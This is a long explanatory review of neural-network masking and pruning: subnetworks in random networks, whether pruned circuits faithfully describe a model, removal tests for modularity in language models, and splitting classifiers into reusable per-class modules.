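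Suppose five units all compute ReLU(x) and have random output weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.5. Keeping only the first, second and fifth gives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1, so the masked network outputs exactly ReLU(x). Keeping the second, third and fourth instead gives −0.8 × ReLU(x). Five units have only 32 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so a larger network is more likely to contain a subset with a suitable sum.

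Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give a similar argument for whole networks. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork is close enough to a good trained network to match its accuracy, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them is good enough is then roughly:

(1 − q)^S

If q is one in a million and S is ten million, this is about 0.00005. The formula assumes the subnetworks are independent, but they share weights, so it is only a heuristic.

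To find good subnetworks, Ramanujan and colleagues give every random weight a score and keep the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent updates the scores but not the weights. It also updates the scores of unused weights, so those weights can return later. With this method they found a subnetwork of a large untrained image classifier, Wide ResNet-50, that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet.

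In these experiments the weights stay random and only the mask is learned from the data, whereas the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that still need training. The results show that a mask can produce good performance even when there is no mechanism to find, so good performance alone is weak evidence that a mechanism was there before. They don't prove that masks over trained networks find only accidental mechanisms.

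A useful control is to train the same kind of mask on a random copy of the network. Cao and colleagues ran one on BERT, either randomising its layers and keeping its word embeddings (the learned lists of numbers that represent individual words) or randomising both. Their scores were:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
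| Grammatical structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

On grammatical structure, the mask and output layer score 33 points higher with trained layers than with random ones, which is good evidence that BERT's layers learned something relevant. On parts of speech the gain is only 6 points, so the score of 93.4 alone is little evidence that those layers learned much about them. Cao and colleagues explain that parts of speech depend mainly on the word itself, which the embeddings already represent. With random layers, their method and the usual extra network score almost the same on grammatical structure and name-finding, although they claim that their method is much less able to learn these tasks from random models. The only large difference is for names when the embeddings are random too, where the extra network scores 53.3.

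The position of the remaining weights better supports subnetwork probing. In trained BERT, the masks for parts of speech kept more weights in early layers, the masks for names kept more in later layers, and the masks for grammatical structure fell in between. Other researchers had found the same order with a different method. In BERT with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly across the layers.

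The number of gates limits how much a mask can learn. Cao and colleagues found that 72 gates, one for each weight matrix, were enough for high accuracy on parts of speech and grammatical structure. Seventy-two yes-or-no choices can't hold much knowledge of grammar, so most of it must have come from BERT and the trained output layer. One gate per weight would make 42 million choices. Finer masks are more useful for describing a mechanism in detail, but they also have more capacity to create one that wasn't there before.

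This problem remains even when the circuit is small. A search for the 30 parts out of 10,000 that give the lowest loss covers more than 10⁸⁷ possible combinations.

### Testing the circuits in a replication

The online replication of the work by Gao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. It trained small weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The first was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The second used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first person named. The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

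Much of the original result held up. On both pronoun tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. The author then compared the circuits with the unpruned models and found several differences.

The author also turned the first pronoun task into a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the required word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Training would not have taught the model the nonsense pattern, so the mask must have assembled the behaviour from parts that the model uses for other things. The author acknowledges that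 the larger circuit is some sign that the behaviour was not there before, but someone who saw only that circuit would have no way of knowing that it was unusually large.

A pruned circuit for the real pronoun task left out an important step. In the original model, one attention head directs the last token's attention strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that compute this attention pattern, so the head averaged over all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because the nodes that carry the information were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an equal average contained little besides the name. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't attend selectively to the name.

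Some nodes also changed their role. One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. After pruning, another node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first person named, and the node directly lowered the score for "him". In the original, its activation there did not depend on that person's name. A node in the punctuation circuit distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. Labelling such nodes from their activations in the pruned circuit therefore misdescribes what they do in the original model.

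Other failures appeared on prompts outside the data used for pruning. In the task with two names, the author pruned using only prompts where the two people had different genders. On these prompts, matching the first person's gender gives the same pronoun as choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different pronouns when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun on 89% of prompts with different genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

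Of 100 pruning runs on this model, with different random starting masks and data orders, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the wrong rule. Choosing the smallest or most accurate circuit would therefore not reliably identify the rule that the model used.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits describe the model. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damages its performance on the task, and they used one circuit to predict errors that the unpruned model then made. The prediction is stronger evidence, because deleting the nodes could cause damage even if the circuit is incomplete. In the pronoun circuit with the missing attention pattern, for example, the nodes that carry the name's gender could well be essential to the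 full model too.

### The normalisation loophole

Transformers rescale the residual stream before certain steps, a process called layer normalisation. The last rescaling comes just before the model calculates its output. In the replication, the residual stream was smaller in the pruned models before this last rescaling, so normalisation enlarged it more.

This gives pruning an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose the stream in the original model has length 10, and many nodes together contribute 5 in the direction that favours the right word. Dividing by the length gives 0.5. A circuit with only a tenth of those nodes might contribute 0.5 to a stream of length 1, which gives the same result. The circuit looks sufficient, although it supplies only a tenth of the original signal. The rescaling of output scores that Gao and colleagues apply after pruning could have a similar effect.

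The author prevented this by recording the scale factors in the original model and using the same ones in the pruned model. In the example, the small circuit's contribution would then shrink to 0.05. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so part of their earlier compactness had come from normalisation.

Larger circuits were not always more faithful. Fixing the scale factors improved performance on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one. The author found this surprising, and points out that all 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings. An unlucky choice could have affected all of them, so the contrast between the two models is weak evidence about the effect of fixing the scale.

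### What the failures count against

The author limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm. The results don't show that training models with sparse weights is a mistake, since a sparse model could have a simple mechanism that this kind of pruning misses. The results also come from a variant of the original algorithm that sets closed nodes to zero instead of their average values. With averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task had around 100 nodes. It is an open question how many of the failures would remain with averages.

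One remedy is to check whether a circuit contains the nodes that matter most to the full model. The author ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated alone, then looked for the top 20 or so in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no clear meaning, and the author suspects they only keep the network's activations in their normal range. A circuit without them might still correctly explain how the model chooses a pronoun, so the author does not fully trust this measure.

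Mask training can also use the stricter test that a reader of the replication proposed, which ablates random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside a circuit. In the three-unit network with λ = 1, ordinary training selects h1 alone, with a loss of 1, over all three units, with a loss of 3. If each unit outside the circuit instead has an even chance of removal at every training step, h1 alone gives the right output when h2 and h3 are both present or both absent, and an error of 6 when only one is missing. The average error is 3, so the loss is 4. The loss for all three units is still 3, now the lowest of any choice. Random removal leads to the complete mechanism because it stops h2 and h3 from cancelling reliably.

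An adversary would search for the most damaging subset instead of drawing one at random. The reader warns that an unrestricted adversary can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs, and suggests limiting it to one subset per batch of prompts. The reader also expects these methods to make fixed normalisation factors unnecessary, but the replication did not test this.

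Stricter training would probably produce larger circuits. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced supposedly irrelevant nodes with random samples of the values those nodes take on ordinary text, and found this criterion much harder to satisfy than replacement with averages. Their central finding, that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, therefore needs retesting with a stricter pruning method. The replication's author lists this as a next step.

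## Whether separate abilities use separate weights

Researchers test whether two abilities, A and B, use different parts of a network by finding the weights or neurons tied to A, removing them, and measuring both abilities. If only A fails, and removing B's parts makes only B fail, the two abilities depend on different parts. A mask trained for one behaviour can't show whether a network is modular, because the same parts may also serve other behaviours.

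### How to read a damage matrix

A damage matrix has one row for each group of parts that researchers remove and one column for each ability they then measure. Here is an invented example for a language model, with losses in percentage points of accuracy:

| Neurons removed | Loss in Spanish | Loss in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish group | 30 | 12 |
| Arithmetic group | 11 | 14 |
| Random group of the same size | 10 | 12 |

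The random group is the same control that Li and Subramani used for circuits. Subtracting its losses leaves the Spanish group with a loss of 20 points in Spanish and none in arithmetic, so that group is selective. It leaves the arithmetic group with a loss of only 1 point in Spanish and 2 in arithmetic. Without this control, the arithmetic group's original 14-point loss in arithmetic could be mistaken for evidence of an arithmetic module.

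In a modular network, the diagonal entries, where the removed group matches the measured ability, are large, and the rest are close to zero. A row with large entries everywhere suggests that all the abilities share some parts of the network.

A single random group can happen to be unusually harmful or harmless. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) therefore draws its random neurons with five different seeds.

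### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, asked whether networks use different weights for different operations, and whether they reuse the same weights when they have to do the same operation twice. They trained small networks, froze them, and then trained one mask per operation over the individual weights. Inverting a mask removes that operation's weights and keeps all the others.

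In the test of specialisation, the network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. In the test of reuse, it had to add two separate pairs of numbers, and each pair had its own input and output units. A feed-forward network had these accuracies after each removal:

| Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
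|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |

| Weights removed | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Those for the second sum | 92% | 21% |

Each of the two sums hardly depended on the weights used for the other, so the network had learned addition twice. Addition and multiplication were harder to separate, although they are different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two tasks share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on how similar they are.

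They also conclude that typical networks specialise, but the removals support this only in part. Removing the weights for multiplication ruined addition too, but there were 3.8 times as many of them as weights for addition, so removing that many at random might have done the same. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps and carries a memory between them, removing either group left accuracy on both operations at 6% or below. The masks look more specialised when only one operation's weights are kept. With only the weights for addition, the feed-forward network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, because it added even when the input specified multiplication. But mask training deletes whatever addition doesn't need, so it would tend to produce this result even in a network where the two operations share many weights.

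To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited the network for the two sums so that its hidden layers could not tell the pairs apart. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. But when they removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, the network still got about 90% on both sums. It evidently contained several subnetworks that could each do the addition. A small entry in a damage matrix can therefore mean that another subnetwork compensated for the removed weights.

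The failure to reuse weights also appeared in a language task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all the commands, then trained masks on a subset that included "jump" alone but not in combination with other words. The subset still covered all the rules, yet the masked networks did poorly on the missing combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had stored separate weights for particular combinations. Another possible explanation is that the mask relies on a shortcut that works only on the subset, as the pronoun circuits in the previous section did.

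### Subroutines within one task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for separate parts within a single task. The network's task was to pick the odd one out of four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network might check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or learn the combination as one pattern.

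They trained a mask for each check and ran two tests. In the first, the subnetwork for "inside" should do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition. In the second, they removed that subnetwork from the full network, which should then do worse on "inside" than on "touching". They used three pairs of visual rules and two kinds of grammatical agreement, and tested two image networks and a small version of BERT.

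Every subnetwork passed the first test. In the second, removing the subnetwork had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of the 16 combinations of network, task and check. In one network whose task combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, the check for touching seemed to occupy a small module, while counting was spread more widely. Pretraining on ordinary text made BERT's results more consistently modular, but pretraining on images brought no clear benefit.

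Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random weights. As in the earlier experiments on random weights, masks could still isolate subnetworks that passed the first test. Removing these subnetworks mostly produced a different pattern than in trained networks, but three of the six results for the image network ResNet-50 were indistinguishable from random.

This comparison probably favours the trained networks. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one with the largest selective damage on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks without a separate search. Even so, the stronger results are evidence that a network can separate two computations it performs on the same images.

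### Neurons for subjects and languages

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, applied the removal test to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, three language models whose feed-forward layers have 939,008 neurons in total. One experiment divided text into four academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social science, and elementary science. The other compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

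For each neuron, they calculated how much of its activity belongs to each domain:

share of neuron n for domain d = M(d, n) / sum of M(k, n) over all four domains k

M(d, n) is the neuron's average absolute activation on text from domain d. A neuron with averages of 7, 1, 1 and 1 across the four domains has a share of 70% for the first, and one with no preference has 25% for each. After setting aside the 0.1% of neurons most active overall, they took the 2% with the highest share for each domain and set their activations to zero. From the resulting damage, they subtracted the damage caused by zeroing a random group of the same size.

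| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the matching domain | 0.121 to 0.181 in accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 0.031 to 0.076 in accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |
| Largest overlap between two groups | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The language results come from 96 passages per domain and measure the model's loss, or how badly it predicts each next token. An increase of one nat means the probability of the right token falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.7. The largest effect was in Mistral, where removing the Chinese group raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, a factor of about 5,000, and the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. Removing just a quarter of that group raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

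In the subject experiment, a simple linear classifier could identify the subject from a model's activations more than 85% of the time, although no neuron passed the 60% threshold. The models therefore represent the subject without dedicated neurons. A classifier can add up weak signals from thousands of neurons, none of which has to be specialised.

There seems to be some selectivity for subjects, though far less than for languages. Armstrong and colleagues call the subject matrices flat, but if accuracy runs from 0 to 1, removing a subject's group lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points beyond the random baseline, and on the others by 3 to 8 points. They also state that the damage to the matching subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage to the rest. That can't be right for the model whose average damage to other subjects was 0.031, since even the smallest average damage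 to the matching subject, 0.121, is 3.9 times as large.

The two experiments are also hard to compare because accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't fall much below chance, while prediction loss has no such limit. The share formula may also favour languages over subjects. Suppose a neuron has a background activation of 0.1 everywhere and rises to 5 on one biomedical token in 200. Its average is about 0.125 on biomedical text and 0.1 on the other three subjects, so its share is only 29%. If it rose to 5 on one Chinese token in ten, its share for Chinese would be 66%. A neuron could therefore respond only to rare technical terms and still fall well below the threshold.

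The small overlap between groups is weak evidence of modularity. Two random groups with 2% of the neurons each would overlap by about 1%. Most pairs of subject groups overlap by less than that, but a neuron's shares must add up to 100%, so a high share for one domain leaves little for another.

### What else a group of neurons does

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems in English. Accuracy after each removal was:

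| Neurons removed | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, so the "code" group does more than code. The damage matrix for languages looked almost perfectly diagonal partly because its columns were the same four domains used to define the groups. If GSM8K is added as a fifth column, the code row has a large entry off the diagonal.

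These figures are noisy. Armstrong and colleagues used 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, and they tested only one random group of neurons per model. Removing that group lowered accuracy by 8.0 points in Llama and 6.7 in Mistral but raised it by 5.3 in Qwen, which they attribute to sampling. They call the Qwen results conservative because of this high baseline, but a higher baseline makes the losses look larger. Removing the code neurons still lowers accuracy by 12.0, 32.0 and 22.7 points relative to the intact models.

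The smaller differences are much weaker evidence. Relative to removing random neurons, removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10 points and barely affected the other two models. The difference is only about two standard errors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it follows the amount of Chinese mathematics in the training data, but they presumed this amount and did not measure it. If they were right, one would expect the largest effect in Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

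A large rise in prediction loss also doesn't show which part of a language ability was lost. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, close to where the model chooses its next token, so removing them might mainly stop the model from writing in those languages while leaving much of its comprehension intact.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) provides some evidence for this possibility. Le and Li tested Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Removing Chinese neurons chosen for how often they were active lowered accuracy on the Chinese test only from 34.7% to 34.1%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 31.7%. Armstrong and colleagues also chose neurons by activation, but found that removing them severely damaged text prediction. Both results could hold if such neurons matter for producing text but not for picking the right answer.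 However, the two studies used different models and selection rules, and 34.7% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Le and Li propose choosing neurons by relevance instead, tracing the model's output back through the layers to work out how much each neuron contributed. Removing the Vietnamese neurons found this way lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, but also by 10.6 in English and 6.5 in Chinese, while removing random neurons lowered it by only 1 to 2. They call such neurons selective but not exclusive. Even that description is too strong for the Chinese and English neurons. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy in Chinese less than removing random ones did. Removing the English neurons lowered accuracy slightly more in Vietnamese (8.7 points) than in English (7.7), after subtracting the effect of random removal.

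The method of choosing neurons affects the results of other studies too. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found language-specific structure in their audit of 17 models, but the language whose neurons had the more one-sided effect changed with how neurons were scored. They recommend choosing neurons on one set of data and testing them on another. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of each neuron's activations across languages, including negative values, and reports up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron. When disabling a group of neurons does little selective damage, the result may therefore be due as much to a poor choice of neurons as to a lack of specialisation.

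### Whether modular data makes modular weights

Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to the training data. English, Chinese and code use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts neurons that are rarely used for English. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them adjusts mostly the same neurons. On this view, separate groups of neurons form "where and only where" the training data was modular at the level of tokens.

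The explanation is plausible, but the study did not manipulate the training data. It compared finished models on two sets of domains that differ in vocabulary, breadth, text length and measurement method, any of which might account for part of the contrast. The same caution applies to the study's finding that damage grows with model size, because the three models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

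*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed groups of parameters from six models and measured how well the models still matched people's brain activity. Removing English or French parameters affected the match for English and French participants more than for Chinese ones, which fits the explanation that languages with more in common share more parameters. But removing a shared core did more damage than removing any language's own parameters, so the separation is only partial.

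Csordás and colleagues came closer to an experiment on the data. They trained one network on a series of tasks that all used the same pictures of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could have undone the scrambling, yet the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. This supports the idea that differences in input format are enough to produce separate weights. However, the network learned the tasks one after another, with the weights from earlier tasks frozen, whereas a language model trains on all its languages together.

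The "only where" half of the claim is harder to defend. In the experiments by Lepori and colleagues, some networks separated the two checks even though both used the same images. Their masks selected single weights, whereas Armstrong and colleagues removed whole neurons, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Two abilities can use different weights but the same neurons, so the claim may hold for neurons and fail for weights.

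One could test this directly by training two language models on the same English text, but giving every word in the biology passages of one model's text a different token from the one it has elsewhere. This would change the token overlap between biology and the other text, but not the content. If the explanation is right, removing biology neurons should do much more selective damage in the model with the separate vocabulary.

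## Cutting a classifier into one module per class

Software engineers build large programs from modules, separate parts that they can test, reuse and replace one at a time. Some want to do the same with classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of n classes. They cut a trained classifier into n modules, each a yes-or-no classifier for one class. They choose this division in advance, then look for the neurons or weights to put in each module, whereas the researchers in the previous section looked for parts that might already be separate in the network.

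The aim of cutting a classifier into modules is to avoid retraining. *Can you break a trained neural network into reusable parts?* (2020) explains that developers who want to add or remove a class usually have to gather new data and train the whole network again. With modules, they could leave one out, swap in a better one from another network, or combine a few into a smaller classifier. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview from the same laboratory, describes an ordinary trained network as one dense block of weights without such parts.

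A module can serve these purposes even if it doesn't correspond to a separate part of the original network. For reuse, it has to be accurate, small and easy to combine with others. Showing that the original network handles a class separately would also require the removal test from the previous section.

### How to build a module

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, worked with fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer before. Here is an invented network with four hidden neurons that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and lorries:

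| Neuron | Active on | Raises the score for | Lowers the score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cats and dogs | Cat and dog | None |
| 2 | Cats | Cat | Dog |
| 3 | Dogs | Dog | Cat |
| 4 | Lorries | Lorry | None |

To build the cat module, one runs the training photographs of cats through the network and deletes every neuron whose activation is zero on all of them. This removes neurons 3 and 4, which contributed nothing to the network's output on those photographs, so that output stays the same. A neuron that is active on even one of the photographs is kept.

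The module can now recognise cats but can no longer rule them out. A photograph of a dog activates neuron 1, which raises the cat score, and no remaining neuron lowers it. Pan and Rajan found that a module at this stage classifies essentially any input as its own class. They therefore restore some of the deleted neurons after running photographs from the other classes through the network, about as many in total as they used from the module's own class. In a network with 200 classes, a module built from 1,000 photographs of its own class would need about five from each of the other 199. In the example, this step restores neurons 3 and 4.

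Next, they reduce the output layer to two outputs, "cat" and "other". Each weight into "other" is the average of the corresponding weights into the outputs for every class except cat. They then delete neurons that contribute only to "other", such as neuron 4. They keep neuron 3 because it also lowers the cat score. To classify a new photograph, they run all the modules and combine their answers in a vote.

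The same steps for the dog module also end with neurons 1, 2 and 3. The two modules contain the same neurons, although neuron 2 responds only to cats and neuron 3 only to dogs. Each detector needs both of these neurons because evidence for one animal is evidence against the other. Some of the overlap between per-class modules therefore comes from building yes-or-no detectors and would appear even in a network with highly specialised neurons.

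Convolutional networks, a common design for images, need a different way of deleting parts. Their kernels, which are small grids of weights, slide across the image and produce an activation at each position. Deleting a kernel because it is inactive in one corner would remove it everywhere. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, instead record the positions where a kernel's output was zero on every image of the class, and keep those positions at zero in the module. The kernels stay because other positions still use them. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extends the approach to networks that process sequences.

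### How well the modules work

Pan and Rajan tested the convolutional method on nine networks, three sizes of ResNet on each of three sets of photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes. When they recombined all the modules of a network, accuracy was on average 1.77 percentage points lower than the original's. The largest drop was from 85.3% to 78.6%, in a 10-class network.

Pan and Rajan compared each module with the full network using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that two sets share by the number found in either. Because a module is a subset of the network, the index here is the share of the network that the module keeps. It averaged 0.63, and they conclude that the modules differ significantly from the full models. But this average doesn't show that different classes use different parts, because two modules that each keep 63% of a network must share at least 26% of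 it, and two chosen at random would share about 40%.

Some of the figures are also hard to explain. In the three networks with 200 classes, modules kept 30% to 43% of the network before the step that deletes neurons serving only "other", and 71% to 75% after it. A step that only deletes neurons can't make a module larger, so the two versions must differ in some other way.

The reuse results were mixed. Pan and Rajan took modules for two classes of the same dataset and compared them with a new network trained on only those classes. The modules were 2.5 points more accurate on average, possibly because they came from a network trained on many more images. When the two classes came from different datasets, the modules were 12.06 points less accurate than a new network. A module for one dataset has never been trained to reject inputs from another. After Pan and Rajan adjusted each module using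 examples of the other class, the modules were still 7.63 points less accurate.

Their motivating case was Google Photos labelling a photograph of a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 202 classes, including people and gorillas, then tried several repairs. Replacing the gorilla module with one from a better network raised overall accuracy from 26.6% to 27.2%, while leaving the module out lowered it to 24.0%. They conclude that modules can solve the problem. However, overall accuracy across 202 classes is a very poor measure of how often the network labels people as gorillas.

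### Learning a mask for each class

Pan and Rajan keep a neuron if it is active on a class, whether or not its activity matters. Training a mask gives more control over a module's size. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) freeze the trained weights and choose which ones each module keeps, using the scoring method that Ramanujan and colleagues used on random networks. A small extra layer, trained along with the mask, converts the original network's n class scores into a yes-or-no answer.

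They wanted the modules to overlap. To classify two classes, a device has to store every weight that either module uses, so two modules with 10% of the weights each could need anything from 10% to 20% of the network. Kingetsu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differing from the other modules:

loss = classification error + α × average distance of the module's scores from the mean scores of all modules

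The test used a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits. With 10% of the weights in each module, two modules together used 17.5% of the network's weights without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The overlap, measured as shared weights divided by the combined total, was about 14% without the penalty and 64% with it. The original network was the same both times, so its structure can't account for the difference. The overlap of learned modules depends heavily on the training objective.

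Kingetsu and colleagues also compare their overlap with that of the 2020 method, for which they list values between 0.43 and 0.78. They count higher values as better, whereas Pan and Rajan count lower ones as better. The figures may also measure different things, because Kingetsu and colleagues define the index as the similarity of two modules, while Pan and Rajan, in both papers, describe theirs as comparing a module with the full network.

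To show that each module handles only its own class, Kingetsu and colleagues tested modules on other classes. The module for the digit 0 scored over 98% at detecting zeros, but only about 44.4% at detecting ones in a set where half the digits were ones. A perfect zero detector would get the same score, however it was built. It would miss all the ones and wrongly accept the zeros, which make up a ninth of the other half, so it would be right on 8/9 of one half, or 44.4% overall. The test therefore confirms that the module detects zeros, but gives no evidence about which weights the original network uses to detect them.

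Kingetsu and colleagues cite the earlier experiments with masks over random weights as a reason to expect a trained network to contain a subnetwork for each class. That is a sensible inference if the goal is reuse. But they did not run their own method on random weights, which would have shown how much the trained weights contributed.

Qi and colleagues developed two other methods of this kind. CNNSplitter searches for the kernels a convolutional network needs for each class, and SeaM searches for the individual weights needed for a whole target task. A later paper, *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023), reports that CNNSplitter's modules still kept 56.76% of the kernels and lost 2.89 percentage points of accuracy on average. Cutting up a simple network with 4,224 kernels took at least three hours.

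### Building a five-class classifier from ten modules

Suppose a developer has a network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and needs one that distinguishes only aeroplanes, birds, cats, ships and lorries. The developer keeps the modules for those five classes and discards the rest. The developer can then run all five on each photograph and choose the class with the highest score, or merge them layer by layer, including each shared neuron only once.

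There are 252 ways to choose five classes from ten, and 1,013 ways to choose two or more. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, built all 1,013 classifiers from VGG16, a standard convolutional network, using four methods. GradSplitter and INCITE cut up an ordinarily trained network. GradSplitter learns which kernels each class needs, while INCITE changes groups of neurons and measures the effect. MwT and MODA are discussed below and train the network to be modular. These are the averages over all the classifiers, without retraining after the modules were combined:

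| Method | Accuracy | Size of one module | Weights shared by two modules | Shared weights as a share of both modules combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, uncut | 95.2% | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 89% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 96% |
| MwT | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 94% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 35% |

The third and fourth columns are percentages of the original network's weights. The last column is the Jaccard index, calculated here from the averages in those two columns, so it is approximate.

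GradSplitter's accuracy is close to the uncut network's, but its modules are poorly suited to building new classifiers. They run separately, so a five-class classifier uses 5 × 58.7% = 294% as many weights as the original ten-class network. The developer could do better by keeping the original network and comparing only the five relevant scores. Removing a class is just as easy, because the developer can ignore its output. Per-class modules are therefore worth having mainly if they make the network smaller or can be moved to a different network.

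Ngo and colleagues merge MODA's modules instead. Averaged over all the classifiers, the merged networks had 93.9% fewer weights than GradSplitter's combinations. The reduction in computation was smaller, at 80.4%, because MODA's early convolutional layers barely shrink, and convolutional layers account for 94.3% of VGG16's arithmetic but only 43.8% of its weights.

Moving a module to another network is harder, since the two networks may produce scores on different scales. If one network's scores usually lie between 0 and 5 and the imported module's between 0 and 20, the combined network will predict the imported class too often. Ngo and colleagues add a small calibration layer that learns to adjust the scores, so replacement still needs some training, about three to five passes through the data. In tests on weak networks, accuracy on the replaced class rose by 10.11 points in those that had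 memorised too small a dataset and by 13.97 points in those that had trained too briefly. With CNNSplitter's replacement method, which does not calibrate the scores, the same modules gave gains of 0.9 and 0.31 points.

All these tests combine modules and measure the accuracy of the result. None removes a module's weights from the full network to see which classes fail. Even when Pan and Rajan "removed" the gorilla module, they only left it out of the vote, and its neurons stayed in the other modules. Two of GradSplitter's modules share 55.3% of the network's weights, which is 94% of either module, so deleting one would remove nearly all the weights the other uses and probably make the other's class fail too.

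### Training the network to separate its classes

Researchers turned to modular training because cutting up finished networks was slow, reduced accuracy and left large modules that shared most of their weights. Qi and colleagues call their alternative "modularizing while training", or MwT. It aims to increase cohesion and reduce coupling, two standards borrowed from software engineering. Here, cohesion is how much photographs of the same class use similar kernels, and coupling is how much different classes use the same kernels.

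MwT attaches a small mask generator to each convolutional layer. For every photograph, the generator produces one number between 0 and 1 per kernel and multiplies the kernel's output by it. The loss compares these lists of numbers:

loss = classification error + α × (1 − similarity within classes) + β × similarity between classes

The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if no kernel is switched on in both. After training, each class's module keeps the kernels that are switched on for more than a chosen fraction of that class's photographs. Qi and colleagues report that modules kept 14.58% of the kernels on average and that accuracy fell by 1.13 points.

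The table above makes MwT look much worse, partly because Ngo and colleagues tested it under different conditions, without the retraining that its modules need after being combined. MwT also selects only kernels. It copies the fully connected layers, which hold more than half of VGG16's weights, into every module, so a module with few kernels can still be large.

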